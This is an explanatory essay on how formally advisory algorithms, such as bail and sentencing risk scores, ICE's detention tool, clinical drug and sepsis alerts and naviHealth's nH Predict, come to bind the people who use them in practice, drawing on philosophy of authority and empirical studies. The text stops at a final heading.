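# Advisory algorithms that become binding in practice

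## What makes a tool advisory, and what would make it binding?

An advisory tool is an algorithm whose output a named person is formally free to reject. Bail judges see scores that estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date, doctors see alerts about patients whose condition may be worsening, and loan officers see credit scores. Staff in some organisations largely ignore the output. In others they follow it almost every time, because departing from it is risky, slow or punished. A formally advisory output has de facto binding force when it determines what people do, whatever they think of the case.

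An invented example shows how an advisory score can become binding. A caseworker in a benefits office reviews claims for housing support, and software scores each claim from 1 to 20 for the likelihood of a serious error. The office manual describes the score as "for information", but a later page adds that staff normally hold payment at 15 or above. To pay a claim at or above that line, the caseworker must write a justification, and every quarter auditors open only the files in which she departed from the score. She reads a claim with a score of 16, finds every document in order, and holds the payment anyway.

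Nobody ordered her to hold it, and she read the file correctly. To describe what happened, we need to know what kind of output she saw and what made it hard to refuse.

### Four arrangements

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, places decision systems on a spectrum, from the least to the most reliant on an algorithm:

1. No algorithm. The person decides from the file and from experience.
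2. Prediction only. The person also sees an estimate of how likely an outcome is. A therapist, for instance, sees a patient's estimated risk of self-harm and decides what to do about it.
3. Prediction with recommendation. The person sees the estimate and an action that someone has attached to it. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, gives the example of a lender that recommends refusing applicants below a certain threshold while an employee makes the final call.
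4. Algorithmic rule. The output fixes the outcome, and no one decides the single case.

Advisory tools occupy the two middle positions. Researchers often compare the two ends, a human alone and an algorithm alone, although in courts, clinics and banks a human usually has the last word. The step from prediction to recommendation also matters. Albright studied Kentucky bail judges before and after the state added recommendations to scores they could already see, and found that the recommendations themselves changed decisions.

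The invented manual combines these two positions. "For information" describes a prediction. But a caseworker cannot depart from a prediction alone, because a score of 16 is compatible with paying the claim, holding it or telephoning the claimant. An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, so a caseworker can comply with the score or override it only after someone has attached an action to it. An office that counts departures has therefore already made a recommendation, even if its manual calls the score something else.

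### Where the cutoff comes from

To turn a prediction into a recommendation, someone has to choose the cutoff at which the advised action changes. Suppose a court is deciding whether to detain a defendant who has a probability *p* of missing a hearing or being arrested again. Let *F* be the harm of detaining someone who would have done neither, and *M* the harm of releasing someone who does either. Detention has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F* and release has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, so detention does less harm on average when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two harms are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. It rises to 80% if needless detention is four times as bad, and falls to 20% if the missed hearing or new arrest is.

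More data can improve the estimate of *p*, but it can't determine how many missed hearings are as bad as one needless week in jail. That is a value judgement, and somebody makes it whenever a tool comes with a recommendation, even if they simply pick a round number.

Kentucky's risk tool shows how much depends on the choice of cutoff. It scored defendants from 0 to 24, and a 2011 law recommended release without money bail for everyone who scored below 14. That covered 90% of cases, but judges had previously set no money bail in only 32%. With the same scores, according to Albright, a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, and a cutoff of 2 would have pushed them to be stricter.

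When a city allocates a fixed number of homes to homeless people in order of need, the number of homes determines the cutoff, though somebody still has to decide what counts as need. Bail has no such limit, so judges choose how many people must pay as well as which ones.

Even a prediction can contain cutoffs. Kentucky's pretrial officers reported a defendant's risk to the judge as "low", "moderate" or "high", without giving the points. Someone chose the cutoffs between these labels, at 6 and 14 points, so a judge who hears "high" is also hearing a judgment about what counts as high. The judge learns how the labels rank defendants, but not what probability each label represents.

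Albright's spectrum orders systems by what the person receives and who makes the final decision, but not by how hard it is to override a recommendation. A Kentucky judge could override one by giving a reason over the telephone, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. The hypothetical caseworker writes a justification and waits for the auditors. Both receive a prediction with a recommendation, but overriding it is much harder for the caseworker.

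### Advice, command, threat and influence

Hobbes (1651) pointed out in the chapter *Of Counsell* of *Leviathan* that "Do this" can be either advice or a command. He defined a command as an instruction for which the speaker gives no reason beyond his own will, and counsel as an instruction justified by the good of the person who receives it. The harm of ignoring counsel therefore falls on whoever ignores it, and nobody is obliged to follow it unless they have covenanted to do so. In that case, Hobbes thought, the counsel takes on the nature of a command.

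By this standard, the caseworker's score was an odd kind of counsel from the start. If she decides wrongly, most of the harm falls on the claimant or on public funds. She herself faces an audit for ignoring the score, even when she was right to ignore it. An office that commits itself to a tool's output, through a contract or a performance target, has also come close to covenanting to follow it. Hobbes also noticed that people who are entitled to command often put their commands in the "phrase of Counsell" because it is gentler.

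A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, as when a robber demands your money or your life. Kiener points out in *Coercion* that "worse off" needs a baseline for comparison. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still shapes the debate, distinguished what people normally expect to happen from what morality requires. If auditors normally leave the caseworker's files alone, opening them because she disagreed with the score makes her worse off than she could expect, so she faces a threat. The answer is less clear against the moral baseline, since an employer may fairly ask staff to account for what they do. Some philosophers count only illegitimate proposals as coercion. For them, "fulfil your duties or I will fire you" is not coercion, and they would probably say the same of an honest audit. Their opponents reply that a police officer's lawful "drop the gun or I will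 shoot" is plainly coercive.

That dispute can stay open here, because an audit can determine what the caseworker does whether or not it counts as coercion. The more important point is that almost all theorists, according to Kiener's survey, hold that only a person or a group can coerce. So the software does not coerce the caseworker, but the managers who wrote the audit rule may.

Influence is the loosest of the four terms. It covers anything that moves a decision without an instruction or a penalty, such as a colleague's raised eyebrow or a red border around a high score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion treats mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling as weaker than coercion. The line between influence and coercion is not sharp. Researchers in El Paso put mirrors inside shopping carts to make shoppers conscious of their weight, and at least one philosopher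 thinks the shame this causes can become coercive.

Enoch (2011), in *Giving Practical Reasons*, sorts such cases by how one person gives another a reason to act. An adviser points out a reason that already existed, which Enoch calls epistemic reason-giving. Someone who attaches a penalty changes the circumstances so that an existing reason, such as the wish to keep one's job, now applies, which Enoch calls merely triggering. A request creates a new reason. If Enoch asks you to read a mediocre draft, you have a reason to read it because Enoch asked. A command is meant to work in the same way. For the caseworker, the score of 16 is an epistemic reason to look harder at the claim, and the audit triggers a reason to hold the payment, but neither is a command.

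Advice that people do not treat as optional has an old precedent in the Roman Senate, whose authority the historian Theodor Mommsen described as "an advice which one may not safely ignore". Arendt (1961), in *Between Past and Future*, quotes the phrase while arguing that authority excludes both force and persuasion. Authority has failed when rulers use force, and it is suspended when they argue. On this account, the Senate did not need external coercion for its advice to be heeded. Mommsen's phrase also fits the caseworker's score, but the score is unsafe to ignore because of the audit. If the office dropped the audit, it would find out whether caseworkers still treated the score as binding.

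### What authority adds

Theoretical authority gives people reasons to believe something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses a doctor's diagnosis as its example. Practical authority is the standing to give people reasons to act by telling them what to do, as a legislature does when it sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, base their minimal definition on this contrast alone. Experts as such do not claim obedience, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003), they need not even claim a right to be believed.

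A prediction with a good record can have something like the doctor's standing. A recommendation needs more than a good record, because it also includes a cutoff that depends on how bad a missed hearing is, and skill at estimating *p* doesn't give anyone the standing to decide that.

A content-independent reason is a reason to do something because a certain source said to, whatever it said. Adams, in *In Defense of Content-Independence*, gives the example of a parent who tells a child to go to bed and, when asked why, answers "Because I told you to". If the parent had said "eat your peas" instead, the child would have an equally weighty reason to do that. If a stranger had given the command, the child would have no such reason. Ordinary advice, by contrast, depends on its content. For example, a friend's suggestion to see a dentist is worth following if the tooth is bad.

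One could try a similar swap on the caseworker. If she holds a payment scored 16 but would release it at 14 with the same documents, the score determines her decision. This would not show that she treats the score as an order, because she might simply trust it. Adams allows that expertise can give content-independent reasons for belief.

A pre-emptive reason, an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, goes further by replacing some of a person's own reasons instead of only competing with them. Suppose a shop manager tells an assistant to restock the drinks before the bread, but the assistant thinks the bread is more urgent. If the instruction is pre-emptive, the assistant sets that opinion aside instead of weighing it against the instruction, because the manager has the authority to decide the order of work. A warning that the drinks shelf is about to collapse still counts, because the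 manager's authority does not cover danger.

Some critics of this picture think that what looks like replacement is only a very heavy weight. Others describe it as a presumption, which a person can set aside when something has clearly gone wrong. On any of these views, the caseworker is doing something else. She still considers her knowledge that the claim is sound, but the trouble of an audit outweighs it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished being obliged from having an obligation. A man facing a mugger is obliged to hand over his wallet but has no obligation to, and the caseworker's position is similar.

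De facto authority is authority that is exercised and accepted, whether or not it is justified. Legitimate authority is justified, so its directives do bind those under it. If a man in a reflective jacket starts directing cars through a junction after a crash, and drivers obey because they believe he is entitled to direct them, he has de facto authority. Their obedience does not settle whether he has any right to direct traffic.

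The drivers' belief matters, though Raz's conditions for de facto authority are stricter. People adjust what they buy in response to prices without obeying them. Similarly, a tool could be binding in practice without having any authority if staff follow it only to stay out of trouble.

### Discretion and automation bias

Discretion is the freedom to use one's own judgement to choose among permitted actions. The caseworker formally has this freedom but uses it less with each audit.

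Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it against other evidence, as when a driver follows satellite navigation past a "road closed" sign. The caseworker did not show this bias, because she did check. An inattentive colleague who held the same claim without opening it would leave an identical record. Training in how to question a score might help the colleague but would not help the caseworker.

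A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that studies of risk assessment tools tend to assume automation bias, or uncritical reliance on the tools, without evidence. It also reports that judges differ widely in how far they follow the recommendations, and that they follow them inconsistently for different types of defendant.

Whether a tool's advice has become binding is a separate question from whether that is justified, since staff may follow a poor tool because they fear the audit and ignore an excellent one because nobody checks. Counting agreements cannot show that the advice is binding, because a competent caseworker and a good score will often agree for the same reasons. The informative cases are those in which the person would have decided otherwise. Even perfect records of behaviour could not show that binding advice is justified. Raz's *The Problem of Authority*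 describes the underlying problem as how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. A scoring tool has no will, but the people who chose its cutoff do. The obvious justification to offer is the tool's greater accuracy, but the title of Himma's essay *Just cause you're smarter than me* points to the obvious reply that knowing better may not give anyone a right to tell others what to do.

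## Do judges follow bail and sentencing scores as if they were orders?

Judges mostly do not treat the scores as orders. In American criminal courts, they shift some of their decisions toward the risk score, but they also override it often, and in Pennsylvania they hardly look at it. US immigration officers use a similar tool to decide whom to detain, and they almost never override it when it recommends detention. The software does not obviously explain this difference, which may come from the different positions of judges and immigration officers.

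### What reaches the judge

Courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) shortly after an arrest, when a judge decides whether to release the defendant and on what conditions. It combines nine factors, such as age and criminal record, and can be calculated by hand from the defendant's file. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, their review of research on AI and judges, that the weights seem to come from logistic regression, a common statistical method, with the results rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

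In Utah, the judge makes this first decision without meeting the defendant. *Triage Score* (2026), which analyses a randomised trial of the PSA there, describes judges logging in to an online system and reading the police affidavit and other papers. They decide whether the arrest had probable cause and, at the same time, decide on release and bail. The trial compares decisions judges made with and without the PSA among those papers.

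Northpointe's COMPAS began as a tool for prison and probation staff and later spread to sentencing. The best-known ruling on it, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), describes the report that judges receive. Three bars rate the defendant from one to ten for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, compared with a group of similar people. A separate part lists needs such as housing or drug treatment. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence.

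Where the law tells bail judges to consider only flight and rearrest, a risk score covers nearly everything they must weigh. But a sentence also has to punish and deter, and a forecast of reoffending has little bearing on how much punishment someone deserves. Kentucky requires sentencing judges to consider the results of a risk assessment. Indiana's highest court encouraged judges to use such tools to decide how someone serves a sentence, but not to set its overall length.

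### Loomis and the difference between considering and relying

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report, a background report for the judge, came with a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its measures. The report also included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. The sentences on the two charges included six years of confinement.

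Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process. He could not check the accuracy of the information against him because Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret. The score described groups, although he had a right to an individual sentence, and it took his gender into account. He objected to COMPAS only in sentencing.

The court rejected all of Loomis's arguments. It said he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have disputed the answers. It also said that counting gender made the predictions more accurate, since men and women reoffend at different rates, and that a score weighed with other evidence would help a judge assess the defendant as an individual.

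But the court did restrict what judges may do with it. They may use COMPAS to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the terms of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor on supervision either. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score now has to warn the judge of these limits and of five further points:

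- Northpointe has kept the weighting of the factors secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The comparison group is a national sample, and nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department and not for sentencing.

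The central rule seems hard to enforce. The trial judge had named the risk assessment among his reasons for refusing probation, which looks a lot like using it to decide on prison. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because he said at a later hearing that it would have been the same without COMPAS. That may be true, and Loomis's lawyer did not claim that the other reasons were too weak to support the sentence. But the only evidence was the judge's own account, which he gave after Loomis had challenged him.

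Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but objected that the majority used "consider" and "rely" as if they meant the same thing. In her view, a judge may weigh the score but may not depend on it. This is a good distinction, close to the one between advice and de facto binding force. But a judge who depended on a score could write the same reasons as a judge who weighed it and agreed. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record each time. She admitted that the Supreme Court itself had struggled, with the justices repeatedly asking both lawyers how COMPAS worked and getting few answers.

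Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. Judges in Virginia disagreed with their state's tool far more often.

### Virginia: influence that faded

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and its sentencing commission built a risk score to identify them. The score came into use statewide in July 2002 for drug, larceny and fraud cases in which the sentencing guidelines would otherwise have recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in a simple checklist, on which being under 30 adds 13 points and five or more prior adult incarcerations add only nine. If the total falls below the cutoff, a ticked box on the cover sheet reads "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A judge who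 wants to see the points has to look through the worksheets.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured the effect of the box by comparing defendants just below and just above the cutoff, who are nearly alike except that only one group has a ticked box. Sentences jumped at the cutoff while age, race and previous convictions did not, so the box is the likely cause. Defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

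So the box had an effect, but judges followed its advice in only 44% of the cases in which it recommended diversion. Much of the disagreement was related to age. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older ones with the same score and the same guideline sentence. Age weighs heavily in the score because young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac simulated full compliance and found that young defendants' chance of being locked up would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', compared with an actual rise of 4 points. Judges seem to have been pursuing a different aim from the one built into the score, rather than simply predicting badly.

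Stevenson and Doleac also measured the scheme's overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after it began. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change. Judges became more lenient with people who had the tick and harsher with people who lacked it, although a missing tick was not meant as advice to be harsh. In a separate tool for sex offenders, a high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence and a low score changed nothing, yet sentences for rape became about 24% shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores gave judges cover for lenient sentences they would otherwise have been afraid to pass.

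If prison places had moved from low-risk to high-risk people, crime should have fallen. The main estimate was instead a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. Most other measures and time periods Stevenson and Doleac tried showed no clear change. In a few, new charges appeared to fall after five to seven years, but sentences in that sample had also grown slightly longer, which could explain the drop. The journal version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) reports no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable reduction in incarceration.

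The box's influence did not last either. The jump at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. Judges diverted 45 to 50% of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35 to 40% by 2017. Judges may have tried the tool and decided it was not much use (one Virginia judge, asked about it by other researchers, said "I also don't go to psychics"), or the initial training may have worn off.

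Judges differed, though, and an average can hide a minority who rely heavily on a score. In the half of courts where the box seemed to matter most, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants, partly because Black defendants had higher scores. But judges were also more willing to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score.

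### Pennsylvania: a tool nobody needed

Pennsylvania's legislature called for a sentencing risk tool in 2010, and courts were told to consult it early in the Covid pandemic. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials across the state and found that judges routinely ignored the tool. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". Some did not know their courts were meant to use it, and one did not know how its recommendations would arrive.

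Pruss attributes the judges' neglect of the tool mainly to the organisations around them. Some judges did object to it because they distrusted algorithms, and one told Pruss, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot". But most wanted more data at sentencing, and even those who called themselves cheerleaders for risk assessment dismissed this particular tool.

Over years of public hearings, activists, lawyers and academics persuaded the state's sentencing commission to remove the tool's most controversial parts, including the display of risk scores to judges. The remaining version suggested that judges get "additional information" on low-risk and high-risk defendants, usually by ordering a presentence report. In many counties, including Philadelphia, these reports contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. In other counties, the reports already included a different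 risk score. A report could also take 60 days, so following the advice for a low-risk defendant could mean keeping him in jail for longer. Probation officers, who would have had to write the reports, told Pruss they were relieved that the extra work never came.

Twenty-three interviews cannot show how often judges across Pennsylvania ignored the tool, but Pruss notes that the commission's first analysis of its own data also found no impact. The tool's recommendation was to do some paperwork, and judges did not see a prediction that might have made the paperwork seem worthwhile.

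### Selective use before trial

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts about pretrial hearings and found that they used scores strategically. Judges at these hearings face competing institutional pressures. A score can make a decision look more legitimate, but the tools contain substantial measurement error, and a judge who relies on a faulty score can lose legitimacy. Judges therefore have a reason to cite scores in some cases and not others. If a judge mentions the score mainly when it supports a decision she has already reached, court records will show frequent agreement even though she rarely treated the score as an order.

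Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a working court, judges who received the PSA acted in line with its recommendations about 70% of the time. But across the trial's 1,891 cases, their rates of wrongly strict and wrongly lenient decisions did not differ significantly from those of judges who worked without it. The judges would probably have made many of the matching decisions anyway. The trial does not prove that the PSA had no influence, because it could have improved some decisions and worsened as many others.

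A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which the same review discusses, found somewhat larger effects, with the odds of incarceration about a third lower where courts used a risk tool. This evidence is weaker, and more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that existing studies do not show judges relying on them too much. Their evidence comes overwhelmingly from the United States and covers only a few tools.

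Few studies have asked why judges do not regularly follow risk assessment tools, according to Knes, Lowder and colleagues (2025) in *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making*, who observe that the tools seem able to increase release without money bail. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, a study for the research organisation RAND, argue that the way courts have introduced the tools has limited what they could achieve.

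### Immigration officers and a missing option

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment since 2012. According to *Punishing with Impunity*, a study of data released under the Freedom of Information Act, the government adopted it to reduce detention by limiting it to people who were dangerous or likely to flee. An ICE officer enters details such as criminal history and work status, and the software makes a recommendation, which until June 2017 could be to detain the person, release them or refer the case to a supervisor.

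On 5 June 2017 ICE removed the release recommendation from its risk assessment tool. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, told reporters that the change was meant to align the tool with President Trump's executive order on border security (Defense One, 2018). Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that the tool then recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, though it could still refer cases to a supervisor. Defense One had reported that it would always recommend detention.

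Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Hausman compared decisions just before and just after the change, so a slow drift towards harsher enforcement cannot easily explain the drop. Although the tool had become much stricter, officers overrode it only slightly more often, and when they did order a release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

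Some of the effect may have come from the predictions, because the flight-risk scores changed at the same time and Hausman could not separate their effect from that of the missing recommendation. ICE had also altered the software so that it referred two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors. Albright's Kentucky study is better evidence of the effect of recommendations, because only the recommendations were new there. The ICE case does show that changing the software as a whole can put a new policy into effect without anyone having to persuade officers case by case.

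Even before the change, the officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. The tool was close to binding only when it recommended detention, which the agency already favoured. Bail judges in one study that Hausman cites did the reverse, overriding only 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain.

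### What separates the followed tools from the ignored ones

The most obvious difference between judges and ICE officers is whom they answer to. A judge who disagrees with a score has no supervisor who can reverse the decision the same day, but an ICE officer does. Hausman thinks the officers' lack of independence may explain why they almost never overrode advice to detain. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the same officers freely disregarded advice to release. A hierarchy seems to make advice binding when the advice matches what the people at the top want.

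What a tool recommends also matters. ICE's tool recommended the decision that the officer had to make, and Virginia's box at least named an alternative to prison, but Pennsylvania's tool recommended only that judges order another document and wait for it. Judges also follow advice less when the decision has purposes that the score leaves out. Virginia's judges, for example, were lenient with young defendants despite their scores.

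None of this depends much on whether a particular judge likes algorithms. Robson (2024) similarly criticises earlier research for concentrating on judges' backgrounds and attitudes to technology and leaving out the laws, policies and procedures that determine how judges can act on a score. That dissertation, *Risk Roulette*, is based on watching pretrial hearings and interviewing prosecutors and defence lawyers. The effects of these legal and institutional features are hard to separate because the features tend to occur together. ICE officers, for example, differ from judges in their independence, their training and the law they apply, so comparing the two groups cannot show how much each difference matters.

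Virginia allows a closer comparison, because the same judges received sentencing guidelines and a diversion recommendation on the same cover sheet. A judge who sentenced outside the guidelines had to justify it in writing, and from 2009 the legislature formally considered compliance with them when reappointing judges. Ignoring a ticked box recommending diversion had no such consequences, because a prison term within the guideline range and a diversion both counted as compliant. Judges kept to the guidelines about 80% of the time and followed the box 44% of the time. Part of that gap arises because it is easier to sentence within a range than to match a single recommended action.

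## How does clinical decision support turn into an instruction?

Doctors dismiss most routine drug warnings on their screens with a click, usually without consequences for themselves. But an organisation can turn an on-screen recommendation into something close to an order by attaching tasks and a deadline to it and checking who departed from it. Reporters and patients' families say that something like this happened at naviHealth, a company that manages nursing-home care for American insurers. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, calls naviHealth's tool a planning aid.

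### Alerts that doctors dismiss

When a doctor prescribes a drug, the hospital's software checks it against the patient's other medicines and warns of possible interactions. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. A recent review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues, who found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings in different health systems, with a median of 87%.

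At one large academic hospital in the same review, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and 92% of them were later judged clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians then accepted more of them. Without such a redesign, overriding alerts can become a habit, and clinicians then also miss the few that matter, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. This is the reverse of automation bias, because the clinician rejects the output without checking it.

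Doctors who override an alert can still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) covers 7,098 interaction alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where doctors overrode 92.2%. The most common reasons they gave were "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%) and that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did so, about 60% of the overrides followed the advice in some form.

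Overrides can also reflect something the doctor knows about the patient. One health system warned doctors when they prescribed common painkillers to patients with gene variants that make them break down those drugs slowly. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 such warnings. The rate was 60% when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before and, by subtraction, only about 4% when the patient had not. Doctors have a decent reason to ignore a general warning about a drug if the patient has already tolerated it.

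Override rates can also be low. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, another Saudi study, examined 46,212 medication alerts and found that doctors accepted 71% of them in outpatient clinics and 78% in emergency rooms. The alerts may have been good, the doctors may have been compliant, or both.

### How a sepsis score gains force

Sepsis is a runaway reaction to an infection and can kill a patient within hours. It is hard to spot early, so many hospitals use software that scores patients' pulse, temperature, blood pressure and test results, and alerts a nurse when the score passes a cutoff. Similar scores look for patients who are deteriorating for any reason. An invented ward shows how such an alert can gain force, one change at a time:

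1. The alert stands alone. A banner reads "possible sepsis". The nurse knows that the patient has just climbed the stairs with a physiotherapist, which explains his fast pulse, and she closes the banner.
2. The hospital adds a protocol. Every alert now requires a blood culture, a second blood test and a call to the doctor. The nurse can start the tests herself, but only a doctor can cancel them, so refusing takes more work than complying.
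3. The hospital adds a timer. The nurse must finish the tests within an hour of the alert. If she waits 20 minutes to measure the pulse again, she has used a third of her time.
4. The hospital adds a compliance report. Each month the ward manager receives a list of late and missing tests, with the nurses' names.

The nurse is still right about the stairs, but after the fourth step she has little to gain from acting on that. Suppose a ward has 100 alerts in a month and 20 of the patients have sepsis. If the nurses correctly dismiss 40 false alarms and test everyone else, the ward's compliance is 60%. If they carelessly skip 40 alerts at random, they will miss about eight real cases, but compliance will still be 60%. Only a ward that tests all 100 patients reaches 100%. Good judgement and neglect therefore lower the ward's reported compliance by the same amount.

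A hospital may still have good reasons for such a protocol. If missing a case of sepsis is 20 times as bad as doing needless tests, the cutoff formula for bail decisions gives a cutoff of about 5%, so a nurse who is 90% sure that an alert is false should do the tests anyway. But the hospital has then decided that nurses should test everyone above the cutoff, and the alert is no longer advice.

American hospitals also report the quality of their sepsis care to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people. Managers are therefore under pressure to report good results, and they may pass that pressure on to ward staff.

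### nH Predict as its owner describes it

Many older Americans have Medicare Advantage, a form of Medicare run by private insurers. After a hospital stay, some of them need a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days there after a three-day hospital stay. Medicare Advantage insurers cover the same kind of care but review whether each patient still needs it, and several pay naviHealth to do the reviews. NaviHealth's staff, who include registered nurses, work for insurers rather than on wards.

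In a 2023 investigation reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT report that naviHealth offered to manage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they leave the hospital and to share any savings with the insurer. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients, then produces a report with an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion. It renamed the company Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* from Becker's.

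The company's fullest account of the tool is a court filing, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). According to the filing, about 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, review patients' care and can approve it but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that the care is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, reviews the case. The medical director applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient, without relying on nH Predict.

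Coordinators use the tool to help families prepare for discharge, for example by arranging home care. The tool also helps coordinators choose the date of the next review, but the coordinator makes the final decision. UnitedHealth adds that coordinators have not used the tool to review admissions since May 2023, and that naviHealth does not use it for rehabilitation or long-term hospitals.

Even on this account, the estimate has some influence, because a patient's coverage comes into question on the date of the review. The estimate is also based on what happened to similar patients, whereas the medical director has to decide whether this patient meets Medicare's test of needing daily skilled care that, in practice, only a nursing facility can provide. An 85-year-old who lives alone and heals slowly may meet that test long after the average patient has gone home.

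### What reporters found inside the company

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, had a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The software estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. According to her medical notes, she was in severe pain and could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, according to records that Ross and Herman obtained.

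This is hard to reconcile with the claim that medical directors do not rely on the tool. But it happened in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth. A doctor can also cite the tool's estimate in support of a conclusion reached without it, as bail judges seem to do with risk scores.

The reported target is stronger evidence of pressure. According to STAT's summary of its later stories, on the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* page, naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and employees had to keep almost exactly to the projections or face termination. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, dates the target to 2023 and attributes it to naviHealth's internal documents.

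For a stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to the average of all stays, as "overall" suggests, coordinators could still give a patient four extra days, but they would have to offset them, probably by ending other patients' stays early, even though one patient's need for more care doesn't mean that others need less.

The target also turned a prediction into a recommendation. Once managers measure staff by how closely stays match the estimate, staff are in effect advised to end the stay of a patient like Walter on about day 17, even if no one has written that down.

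For *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, all of which insisted that humans made the final denials. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the subcommittee wrote that employees "may have been pressured" to keep to machine-generated recommendations (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). They asked which policies the company had introduced since October 2025 to stop predictive software from unduly influencing clinicians.

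The same investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, Healthcare Dive reports. The rise overlaps with the company's use of nH Predict, but the figure also includes rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says the tool played no part. The tool cannot explain the whole rise, and the rate alone does not show how much of it is due to the tool.

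### What the appeals can show

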